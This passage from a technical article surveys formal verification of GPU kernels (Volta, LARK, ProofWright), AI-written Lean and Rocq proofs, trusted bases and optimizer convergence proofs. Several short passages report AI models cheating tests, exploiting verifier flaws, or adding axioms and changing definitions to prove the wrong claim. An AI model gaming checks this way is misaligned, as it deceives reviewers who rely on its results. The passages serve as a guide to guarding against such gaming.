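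Zhang and colleagues also ran LARK on ten kernels adapted from popular open-source software. It proved nine correct and found a race in the tenth, which comes from llm.c, a project for training language models in plain C and CUDA. In that kernel's final pass, threads that have run past the end of a row read the row's last item while another thread may be writing it, then discard what they read. The paper's abstract calls this a new bug, but the team says it is benign because it can't change the output. LARK rejects harmless races along with harmful ones because its condition depends on which locations threads access, not on whether they use the values. A one-line rewrite removed the race, and LARK then proved the kernel correct.

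Volta instead uses symbolic execution, as CryptOpt's checker does. It runs one thread until that thread reaches a barrier, then runs the next, and records which threads have read or written each location since they last synchronized. It needs to try only one order of execution, because the researchers proved that if one order shows no race and no deadlock, every order gives the same result. They checked the key step of this proof in the proof assistant Agda. They also proved that every race Volta reports can happen. Volta found known races in five kernels from two open-source projects, OpenMM and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, and reported none after the developers had fixed them.

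### Proving equality over the real numbers

Once Volta has run both kernels on symbols, it has a formula for each output and must decide whether the two formulas are equal. The *softmax* function, which language models use constantly, shows how this works. It turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

FlashAttention uses a version that subtracts the largest input, M, from each number:

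yᵢ = e^(xᵢ − M) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ − M)

The two formulas are equal because e^(x − M) is e^x times e^(−M), and the factor e^(−M) cancels. The real kernel is harder to compare because it reads the list one number at a time and rescales its running total whenever it reaches a new maximum. Volta rewrites each formula as a ratio of two sums, cross-multiplies, and compares the coefficients term by term, much as a computer checks a fast method for multiplying matrices.

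Comparing coefficients is enough for polynomials. Driscoll's team proved that it is also enough for sums of the form

p₁(x)e^(h₁(x)) + … + pₘ(x)e^(hₘ(x))

where the p's and h's are polynomials and no two h's are equal or differ only by a constant. Such a sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. Roughly, the exponential that grows fastest eventually outweighs all the others, so nothing could cancel it unless its coefficient is zero. The same argument then applies to the next one.

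This gives a checker that is sound over the real numbers and also complete for a defined class of kernels. In that class, the number of threads, the array sizes, every branch and every memory address must be known in advance and not depend on the data. Each thread's work then unrolls into a fixed list of steps, so Volta needs no loop invariants.

Volta proved the equivalence of seven versions of matrix multiplication from another tutorial, whose speeds range from 1 to 95 percent of that of NVIDIA's own library. Each comparison took about two minutes. Volta also verified three FlashAttention kernels in under three minutes each, while Z3, the solver that Alive2 uses, failed to verify even one output of any of them. Some of the kernels came from language models: three matrix multiplications by Claude Code, and a convolution that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's after 13 rounds of optimization.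 While verifying the convolution, the researchers found that 64 threads could read from an array of 48 items without crashing the GPUs they tested or triggering NVIDIA's checking tool. Volta reports such out-of-bounds reads as errors.

Volta still leaves a serious gap because it compares only the first thread block of each kernel. The matrices in the tutorial have 4,096 rows and columns, and each block computes a 64-by-64 tile, so Volta checks one of 4,096 blocks. A kernel that computed its first tile correctly and skipped the rest would pass. Human programmers normally write kernels whose blocks all behave alike, but a search rewarded for speed and for passing Volta's check might well find such a kernel, just as Shypula's network found errors in its verifiers. At two minutes a block, checking them all would take about six days on one processor core, though the work is easy to divide among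 many cores.

LARK covers every block. It also compares the kernel with the PyTorch program that defines the task, so nobody has to supply a second, correct kernel. After the race check, an AI agent restructures the kernel's long list of instructions into segments and loops, and proves in Lean that the restructured version does the same thing. The agent then proves, segment by segment, that this version matches the PyTorch operation. The restructuring introduces a loop counter, so the agent can use induction, as in the loop-invariant proof for n × c.

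The tests used the KernelCraft benchmark, which has 12 single operations in Level 1 and five combined operations, including FlashAttention, in Level 2. With GLM 5.3, LARK proved 10 of the 12 Level 1 kernels correct in PTX (NVIDIA's assembly-like language), 10 in HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA) and nine in CUDA. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five Level 2 kernels, and GLM 5.3 proved one. No model could prove either the batched matrix multiplication kernel or the depthwise convolution kernel in PTX or CUDA. The researchers found no errors in either kernel, and every attempt stalled at the same long stretch of the proof. A successful Level 1 proof with GLM 5.3 cost about $73, including spending on failed attempts.

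The proved kernels aren't just slow, easily verified ones. On an NVIDIA H100, the study's 17 PTX kernels, 15 of which LARK proved, ran on average 2.6 times as fast as code from PyTorch's compiler, although the problems were small enough to finish in microseconds.

The results for production kernels warrant more caution. The team rewrote all ten to fit LARK's input format, and in eight of the nine successful cases the rewriting changed what the kernel does. Some changes were minor, such as reading a 64-bit index as 32-bit. But one kernel, from the vLLM server software, is designed to multiply by weights stored in four bits, and the team removed the step that unpacks them, so the theorem covers an ordinary 16-bit multiplication instead.

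ProofWright went less far in this direction. It proved 14 of its 100 kernels equivalent to their PyTorch programs, all of them operations in which each thread computes one output from the matching input. A language model states in Rocq what the kernel computes and proves that this matches the PyTorch program. It then translates the Rocq statement into a VerCors annotation. This step is a weakness because people check the translation by hand. In the printed example for ReLU, the Rocq definition is (x + |x|)/2, which is correct, but the annotation is x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 when x is 2. The printed kernel contains the same mistake, so it meets its annotation. This may be only a misprint, but the method has no way to catch such an error except a careful human reader.

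A kernel can be proved correct over the real numbers and still fail in practice. The two softmax formulas are mathematically equal, but e^100 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. Given the inputs 100 and 100, the first version divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"), while the second returns 0.5 and 0.5. The variance formula that failed the KernelBench-Verified tests would also pass such a proof, because its algebra is right.

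### Proving equality bit by bit

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, prove that a CUDA kernel equals the PyTorch code over actual 32-bit numbers. Ordinary programs, not language models, translate both into Lean. An SMT solver tries to prove them equal, and an AI agent takes over if the solver fails. The translation replaces the parallel threads with a sequence of steps, which is valid only if the kernel has no races. VerCors has to prove the absence of races separately.

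They gave two models 30 problems from KernelBench and up to five valid attempts at each:

| | Equal to the reference | Safe memory use, no races | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

The safety check was the main obstacle for Claude Opus 5. In seven of its eight failures, no attempt passed that check. In the eighth, each check accepted at least one attempt, but no attempt passed both. A safe kernel could also fail the safety check. The model's first kernel for one matrix multiplication was safe, but VerCors could not confirm this until the model added annotations stating the array sizes.

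A kernel that ended with a ReLU shows what equality bit by bit adds. Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, +0 and −0, which differ only in their sign bit. In its first three attempts, Claude Opus 5 wrote the most obvious version of ReLU, which disagrees with the reference on one input:

| Rule for the output | y = −3 | y = −0 | y = 2 | y = NaN | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | +0 | +0 | 2 | NaN | |
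| +0 if y < 0, otherwise y | +0 | −0 | 2 | NaN | Rejected as different |
| +0 if y ≤ 0, otherwise y | +0 | +0 | 2 | NaN | Rejected for lack of a proof |
| y if y > 0 or y is NaN, otherwise +0 | +0 | +0 | 2 | NaN | Accepted |

Since −0 is not less than 0, the first rule passes it through unchanged. The real numbers have only one zero, so Volta and LARK would not detect a difference. The difference seldom matters because the two zeros compare as equal, but dividing 1 by +0 gives plus infinity, while dividing 1 by −0 gives minus infinity. The second rule was correct, and the checker rejected it only because its automation could not match that form to the reference.

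The floating-point standard doesn't fix the last digits of functions such as the exponential, so Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function, as STOKE's validator does with multiplication. A kernel for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) passes if it applies this unknown function to the same input as the reference. When GPT-5.6 Terra substituted a faster, approximate exponential in another kernel, the checker treated it as a different function and correctly rejected the kernel.

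But treating the exponential as unknown also makes the checker reject some good kernels. GPT-5.6 Terra failed all five attempts at softmax because it found the largest input with a library function that ignores NaN, whereas the reference's maximum becomes NaN if any input is NaN. In an ordinary softmax, this difference doesn't affect the output, because the exponential of NaN is NaN, which makes the sum and then every output NaN. The checker can't use this fact because it treats the exponential as unknown.

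The specification for matrix multiplication sets an order of addition, which a kernel must follow to pass. This rules out splitting a sum among threads, which many fast kernels do to gain speed. PyTorch passes matrix multiplications to a library that chooses its own order, so a kernel that matches the Lean definition bit by bit may still differ from what PyTorch returns. The researchers weren't trying to produce fast kernels, and their results don't show that bit-by-bit proof is practical for fast ones.

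### What each system assumes and which kernels it can handle

| System | What has to be true on the real machine | What it cannot handle |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | Rounding does no harm; all blocks behave like the first; Volta's own code is correct | Branches or addresses that depend on data; atomic operations; square roots |
| ProofWright | VerCors and its solver are correct; callers meet the stated conditions; the hand-checked annotations are right | Tensor-core instructions; equivalence beyond one-input, one-output operations |
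| LARK | Rounding does no harm; memory accesses stay in bounds; the Lean models of the GPU and of PyTorch are accurate | The bf16 format and 8-bit numbers; atomic operations; the newest instructions for copying and multiplying |
| Browne, Lee and Salvi's pipeline | The translators, VerCors and the solvers are correct; both sides use the same exponential | Code outside a small part of CUDA; sums in a new order |

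LARK's model gives every program unlimited memory, so it does not treat a write beyond the end of an array as an error. The theorem also covers only the arrays that hold the output. A kernel with a LARK proof could therefore still overwrite other data. VerCors and Volta do check for this.

The models of the instructions can be wrong too. LARK's developers compared theirs with real GPUs on random inputs and found that they had defined one instruction as e^x when the chip computes 2^x. Before they corrected it, LARK could have proved a false statement about any kernel that used the instruction.

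Nobody has measured what share of the kernels in daily use each system could handle. For Volta, Driscoll's team cites three earlier studies of related properties. In the first, 59.5 percent of 2,770 GPU programs made most of their memory accesses in a pattern that didn't depend on the data. In the second, 52 of 76 NVIDIA sample programs accessed the same memory whatever their input. In the third, all 26 scientific kernels met Volta's main assumptions. Kernels that sort or pick the largest few items fall outside the class, including those that many large language models use to route each word to a few specialized parts of the network. Volta also doesn't support square roots, so it can't verify common normalization steps, which LARK can.

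LARK's ten production kernels come closest to a sample of real use, but the team changed the meaning of eight of the nine proved kernels. LARK also does not accept bf16, a 16-bit format that is standard for training large models. Browne's team chose its 30 problems from the part of KernelBench that the translators support, so the success rate of 22 out of 30 applies only to that part, not to KernelBench as a whole.

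If one of these systems can handle a kernel, a reviewer can combine a proof over the real numbers with tests for rounding error. LARK's developers do this, and print the test's numerical tolerance beside the theorem. If the proof has already ruled out missing terms and wrong array positions, the tester can concentrate on inputs that cause trouble in floating-point arithmetic, such as very large numbers and pairs that nearly cancel.

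## Letting an AI write the proof, and what must still be trusted

Language models wrote many of the GPU kernels that passed their tests by cheating, and an AI agent also wrote LARK's proofs about GPU kernels. A reviewer can still rely on the proofs because Lean checks every step, whoever wrote it.

### Why a model that makes mistakes can write proofs

Suppose a model must prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so the model can write a = 2j and b = 2k and conclude that a + b = 2(j + k). A model might instead write a = 2k and b = 2k and wrongly conclude that the sum is always a multiple of four, although 2 + 4 = 6. A proof assistant rejects the second equation because b is twice some whole number, but not necessarily the same one as for a. The model gets an error message and tries again.

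The core program that checks a proof's steps is called the *kernel*. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) considers proofs one of the best uses of language models because the kernel catches made-up steps, so only the time spent on the attempt is lost.

Repeated attempts are also less risky with a proof checker than with tests. When many faulty programs are tested, one may pass by luck, but a sound checker rejects every attempted proof of a false statement. If the checker has a flaw, however, more attempts make it more likely that one will exploit it, as Shypula's network exploited flaws in its verifiers.

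A model can also produce a valid proof of the wrong thing. It can add the claim as an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, or change a definition so that the claim becomes easy. Anthropic guarded against both when Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a program called a comparator confirmed that the theorem matches the statement in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. A reader therefore has to understand only the one-line statement instead of 13 million lines, but few programs have a specification that short.

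### From person-years to weeks

Formal verification used to be rare because people had to write the proofs. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Kleppmann points out that this is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, at eight times the length of the compiler. Kleppmann argues that for most software, the bugs cost less than the proofs would have.

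That has changed quickly. In July 2025, engineers at category.xyz, a blockchain software developer, spent four person-weeks proving by hand that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. They now say they would not be surprised if AI agents could do more than 95 percent of the work. That is a guess, but a much larger project supports it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came almost free. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that *fuzzes* open-source software, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test already states which function to call and what counts as a failure. The team turned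 these tests into statements of this form:

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the functions where the fuzz tests start. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

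OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction, compared with seL4's 23 per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions. The proofs have therefore become longer relative to the code, but people no longer have to write them.

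seL4's proof also establishes much more, because it shows that the code does what its specification requires. The no-crash proofs say little about whether the output is right.

While trying to prove that the programs could not crash, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made the program go past the end of its allotted memory. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies to the repaired program and not to the version people already have installed.

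The guarantee has other limits. Each proof covers one file of machine code for RISC-V processors. Most phones, laptops and servers use ARM or x86 chips, and compiling the same source for those produces a different program that the proof doesn't cover. The model behind the proofs also assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and no libraries loaded while the program runs. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, so 239 is not a success rate.

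In a few cases, the project addressed more than crashes. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, meets the published standard.

### A new algorithm, proved for every input

In October 2026 AI systems also found a new algorithm that came with a formal proof. It solves *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values meets every condition in a formula. Each condition names up to three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was the conjecture that, for some constant c greater than 1, every algorithm needs at least about cⁿ steps on the hardest formulas.

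*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis. Its algorithm counts all the choices that meet the conditions. For every c above 1, however close, it needs fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. According to the paper's page, humans understand "some parts" of the work, so the Lean proof matters more than usual. OpenAI announced a similar result at the same time, also with a Lean proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

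No earlier program used this method, but the problem has a short, complete specification, which is to return the number of choices that meet every condition. A few lines of code that try every choice would serve as a reference program. The lack of an earlier program therefore doesn't prevent a proof when people can state exactly what the right answer is.

The theorem also covers running time, which proofs about compilers and kernels usually leave out. But it counts steps on a mathematical model of a computer, and it promises an advantage only "once n is large enough". Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large that is for OpenAI's algorithm. The version with the best proved bound simply tries every choice unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could ever store a formula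 on which this version does anything new. The result is important for theory, since many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis, but nobody with a real scheduling problem should install the algorithm. (Szeider's figures do not apply to Anthropic's version, which would need its own calculation.)

Szeider also read the statement that OpenAI proved in Lean. It expresses the intended result correctly. Its limit on the running time is weaker than the paper's but still enough to refute the hypothesis. Lean can't do this part of the review, because it checks only that the proof establishes the statement.

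### What still has to be right

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold for the running system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts Signal messages. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and ARM instruction definitions. That is only 0.4 percent of the length of the proofs, but three times the length of seL4's C code. The instruction definitions can at least be reused for other programs.

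A trusted base usually includes a specification, and most of the verified programs in Vempaty's experiment had no general statement about the answer. Even a detailed specification can differ from the thing it describes. Anthropic's project with Theorem also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The team then compared it with CPython, the standard interpreter, on more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95 percent of cases. The other 850 or so were known edge cases, but measuring them required tests against the real interpreter.

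A proof about a running program also needs a model of the machine. LARK's developers defined one instruction wrongly and found the error only by testing real GPUs. The model must also cover the program's surroundings, such as the network and the disk. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the systems' developers had proved correct. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and some crashed servers or returned wrong results.

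If the proof is about a Lean copy of a program, the reviewer must also trust the translation. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions from C into Lean. Lean's integers have no upper limit, whereas the C code uses numbers that wrap around past 2⁶⁴, so a careless copy could hide any fault that wrapping causes. The agent therefore defined operations that imitate wrapping. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they attempted any proofs, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the accepted work covered about 16 percent of CPython.

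The theorems about these copies can cover every input, but only tests show that a copy matches the original, and tests can miss a mismatch on a rare input. The method works well for finding faults. It led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

A proof about source code also depends on the compiler. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers on random C programs generated by Csmith and found more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning. In CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, the wrong code came from parts the proof did not cover. After the developers fixed those bugs, about six processor-years of further testing found no more wrong code. This is some of the best evidence that proofs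 prevent bugs, but only in the parts they cover.

Newer compilers have serious faults too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find bugs that don't cause an obvious failure such as a crash. One is to have a model try to prove a program correct and see where the proof fails. Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026) describes how Claude tried to prove that Rust programs cannot access invalid memory unless they use the keyword `unsafe`. Claude found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that, because of a compiler bug more than seven years old, reads memory it has already released.

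If a proof covers the compiled program instead of its source, the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Anthropic and Theorem did this for RISC-V, and Google DeepMind did it for ARM. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux process on x86, which is harder to model. Leip adds that this approach works for any programming language, since all of them end up as the same kind of machine code. However, each new compilation produces a new file that needs its own proof.

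The last part that must be trusted is the *proof checker*, and keeping its kernel small makes errors less likely. Larger checkers can have many errors. Faisal reports that Claude found more than 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the operating system's core. Kernels of proof assistants have a much better record, but Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a language model exploited an error in the kernel. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk, because a false proof would then have to exploit errors in both.

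### A faster checker found by search

A checker is itself a program, so a search can make it faster. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes a case in which AlphaEvolve sped up a checker. The researchers were studying how to divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between groups. Computer scientists had proved that it is intractable, in the worst case, to guarantee a result at least 98.83 percent as good as the best one. To lower that figure, the researchers needed a better *gadget*, a small network with weighted connections that fits into the existing proof.

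AlphaEvolve found a 19-node gadget that lowered the figure to 98.7 percent. Some of the gadget's connections have 1,429 times the weight of others. Checking such a gadget by brute force is slow, because there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to divide 19 nodes among four groups. So AlphaEvolve also produced a checker that ran 10,000 times faster, partly by ruling out many divisions at once. This made it possible to search much larger gadgets. The researchers then rechecked the final gadgets with the original brute-force program.

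Because of that last step, nobody has to trust the fast checker. It may wrongly reject a gadget and make the search miss a good result, but the brute-force program catches any gadget it wrongly accepts. Running the brute-force program is practical because it checks only the few gadgets the researchers want to publish. STOKE combines quick tests with a solver in the same way. Dropping the brute-force program would save more time, but then the researchers would need a proof that the fast checker is sound.

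### What "formally verified" promises

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He expected proofs to become much cheaper to write, and the growing amount of AI-written code to make them more necessary. He thought people might eventually stop reading that code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

Keles wrote eleven months later that AI had indeed made formal verification mainstream, and is optimistic about it, but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". One can only verify particular properties of a program, and these differ greatly:

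| What the proof establishes | What would still satisfy it |
|---|---|
| A function that reads files never crashes on inputs under 64 MB | A function that returns an empty result for every file |
| Every transaction that a network accepts can pay its fees | A network that accepts no transactions |
| An algorithm counts the solutions of a 3-SAT formula in 2^o(n) steps | An algorithm that tries every choice on any formula a computer could store |

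Keles also argues that a bug report is easier to check than a proof. The report describes one input on which the program fails, and anyone can run the program on that input. A mistake in the definitions, the machine model or the prover can undermine a proof but is much harder to spot. Years of peer review and use by other researchers helped to expose such mistakes in seL4 and CompCert, but both still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than the field's few experts could review.

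Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalize one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, making a similar distinction, welcome this as a way of finding bugs but say it doesn't yet show that the code is correct.

Kleppmann foresaw that the difficulty would move from writing proofs to writing specifications. He expected AI to help with specifications too, and called the risk of losing something in translation manageable. That risk seems larger than he thought, given the specification that described the Raft protocol instead of Etcd's code and the false step of algebra that became a theorem. His prediction fits best when a change must preserve a program's meaning. The old program is then the specification, so people mainly have to trust the machine model and the checker, which they can review once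 and reuse.

For other changes, Keles asks that every announcement state what the proof covers and what it assumes. The Ethereum Foundation does this for a Lean proof about SP1, a system that imitates a RISC-V processor. It lists specific items for a reviewer to check: the official RISC-V model, the tools that convert that model and SP1's code into Lean, and the theorem statements with their assumptions. It claims only that "a number of" SP1's rules match the processor's.

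For some software, such a list would be nearly empty. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. People can still prove particular facts about a user interface, but Keles doubts that it has a single notion of correctness to prove.

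## Checking a new optimizer or heuristic that has no right answer to match

Like Keles's user interface, a new optimizer has no single correct output. It is meant to produce different weights from the old optimizer, so equivalence checking would reject every real improvement. Nobody can write a reference program that returns the best weights either, because nobody knows the best weights for a large network.

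A reviewer can still ask four separate questions:

- Does the code carry out the rule that its developers describe?
- Can anyone prove anything useful about the rule?
- Does it work better than the old rule when other people repeat the experiments?
- What will a network trained with it be like?

### How a search found Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Lion, the best-known optimizer from a program search. The search, run at Google, began with AdamW, the standard optimizer, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. The system inserted, deleted or altered single lines of code, using 45 mathematical functions. It scored each candidate by training a small network with it, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. A random search of more than two million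 programs found nothing nearly as good as AdamW.

An optimizer's results on small networks turned out to be a poor guide to its results on large ones. The training runs that people care about can be over 10,000 times larger than those in the search. In half of 50 searches, the candidates soon began to do worse on a larger task while their scores on the small one kept rising. So the team tested promising candidates on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger, and dropped any that did not beat the existing optimizer.

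Lion keeps one running average m, called the momentum, for each weight w. At each step it takes the new gradient g and computes

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here sign(c) is 1, −1 or 0, and η is the learning rate. The term λw, called *weight decay*, pulls each weight toward zero. The update uses only the sign of c, so apart from the decay every weight moves by the same amount. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one average instead of two.

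Chen and colleagues simplified the program by hand after the search scored it, and only some of their changes preserve what it computes. One line computed a hyperbolic cosine that the next step overwrote without using it, so deleting the line changes nothing. Another part divided a number by its absolute value, which gives the sign except at zero, where the result is invalid. Removing two other functions did change the results, but the team removed them because quality did not drop. The 0.99 is also rounded. The original program's two averaging steps used the constants 0.899 and 1.109, whose product is 0.997, so its momentum covered roughly the last 330 steps instead of the last 100. The team tested the simplified rule thoroughly afterwards, so the rounding probably did no harm, but the search scores are for a slightly different optimizer.

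Checking that code carries out the simplified rule is ordinary program verification. The three lines serve as the reference program for a faster GPU version. The sign function can magnify normal rounding differences. If c is 0.000000001 in one version and −0.000000001 in the other, the two versions move the weight in opposite directions. A tester should therefore compare the values of c and m as well as the final weights. Chen's team stored the momentum in bf16, which LARK does not accept, so LARK could not check that version without changes.

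### What people have proved about Lion

One useful property has a two-line proof. Suppose that every weight starts between −1/λ and 1/λ, and that ηλ is at most 1. Then the new weight w′ satisfies

|w′| = |(1 − ηλ)w − η sign(c)| ≤ (1 − ηλ)|w| + η

≤ (1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ

The first line holds because |sign(c)| is at most 1, and the second because |w| is at most 1/λ. So, apart from rounding error, a weight that starts in the range stays there for any network, data or loss. If a weight starts outside the range, an inequality in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) shows that its distance from the range is multiplied by at most 1 − ηλ at each step.

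How tight this bound is depends on λ. Chen's team trained one image classifier with λ = 10, which keeps every weight within 0.1 of zero. For a language model with 7.5 billion weights, they used λ = 0.01, which only guarantees that the weights stay within 100 of zero. That hardly restricts them, since weights in such models are normally far below 1 in size.

*Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, points out that the search that found Lion provided no guarantee, and works out which problem the optimizer solves. Lion minimizes the loss subject to every weight being within 1/λ of zero. During training, weights outside that range first move into it exponentially fast, and then the optimizer lowers the loss inside it. In a small image network with λ = 10, all the weights were inside after about 200 steps.

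To prove that the second phase makes progress, the Texas group found a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that can only fall as training goes on. The loss doesn't qualify, because momentum can raise it for a while, just as a ball rolls past the bottom of a valley and up the other side. Their function is the loss plus a term that depends on the momentum and is never negative inside the range. They found it by working backwards from some inequalities "with some guesswork". The main proof concerns an idealized version of Lion that updates the weights continuously, using the exact gradient.

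Real training takes separate steps with noisy gradients. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (Dong, Li and Lin, 2024) proves that Lion still converges under these conditions, at a rate proportional to 1/K^(1/4) for K steps. Halving the bound on the remaining error therefore takes 16 times as many steps. Ordinary gradient descent has the same dependence on K, so the theorem is no reason to prefer Lion. The theorem also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, which is false for networks with ReLU. It further assumes that the constants 0.9 and 0.99 move closer to 1 in longer runs, but people normally leave them fixed. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) extends the guarantee to gradients with occasional extreme values.

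Lion now has a better theory in one respect than AdamW, the optimizer it came from. According to *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025), a similar analysis suggests that AdamW also keeps weights within 1/λ, but this analysis can't establish convergence because AdamW lacks a Lyapunov function. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) adapts the analysis of Lion to Muon, an optimizer designed by people that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and limits how far that matrix can stretch its input. So these proofs depend on the form of the update rule, not on whether a person or a machine found it.

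Computers can also help find such proofs. *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (2026) describes a tool that turns a convergence proof into one based on a Lyapunov function, and reports four new proofs. With such tools, a reviewer may not have to wait a year for someone to find a proof by guesswork.

### Adam's mistaken proof

A short, readable rule can still mislead experts. Adam, which is AdamW without the separate weight decay, fits in a few lines and has become the most popular optimizer for neural networks. Leaving out some details, it updates a weight by

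w ← w − η m/√v

where m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. The paper that introduced Adam in 2015 included a proof that it converges. In 2018 Reddi, Kale and Kumar, in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, showed that the proof was wrong and gave an example on which Adam fails.

In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) found a simpler example that covers every setting of Adam's two averages. One weight must stay between −1 and 1. The loss changes from step to step, and its slope cycles through slightly more than 2, −1 and −1. The slopes in each cycle add up to a little more than zero, so the best fixed choice is −1. But Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which shrinks the one large step relative to the two small ones. If neither average has any memory, every step has the same size, so in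 each cycle the weight moves once toward −1 and twice toward 1, and it ends up at the wrong end.

The effect is much weaker with longer memory. The formulas in their proof imply that, with the settings used for GPT-3, Adam goes the wrong way only if the large slope is between 2 and about 2.003. The average penalty is then under 0.002 per step. This helps explain how Adam could train BERT, GPT-3 and many other models successfully without a valid proof.

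Lion does worse than Adam on the same example. With a large slope of 2.1 and the usual constants, its momentum soon settles into a cycle:

| Gradient g | Momentum m before the step | c = 0.9m + 0.1g | Direction of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.023 | 0.231 | Down |
| −1 | 0.044 | −0.061 | Up |
| −1 | 0.033 | −0.070 | Up |

The weight should go down, but it goes up in two steps out of three. Weight decay eventually stops it near 1/(3λ), although the best value in the permitted range is −1/λ. This happens whenever the large slope is between 2 and about 2.3. The example doesn't contradict the theorems about Lion, because the Texas group's main proof assumes exact gradients, and Dong and colleagues assume gradients that are right on average at every step, which is not true of a fixed cycle. Training data seldom arrive in such a pattern, so the example is no reason to avoid Lion, but it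 shows that a reviewer who reads only three simple lines and the title of a theorem can miss a lot.

AMSGrad, the repair to Adam that Reddi's team proposed, also had a faulty proof. It divides by the largest v so far, so that the effect of a large gradient never fades. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that AMSGrad's proof treated some changing settings as equal, a mistake also found in Adam's proof. They gave a counterexample and several fixes. Heilman and Mohanty report gaps in another published example, whose loss functions are discontinuous except in one special case. A proof assistant would have rejected each faulty step. It would be sensible to ask for a machine-checked proof for a new optimizer, and then to compare the proof's assumptions with the settings people will use.

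### Whether it works better

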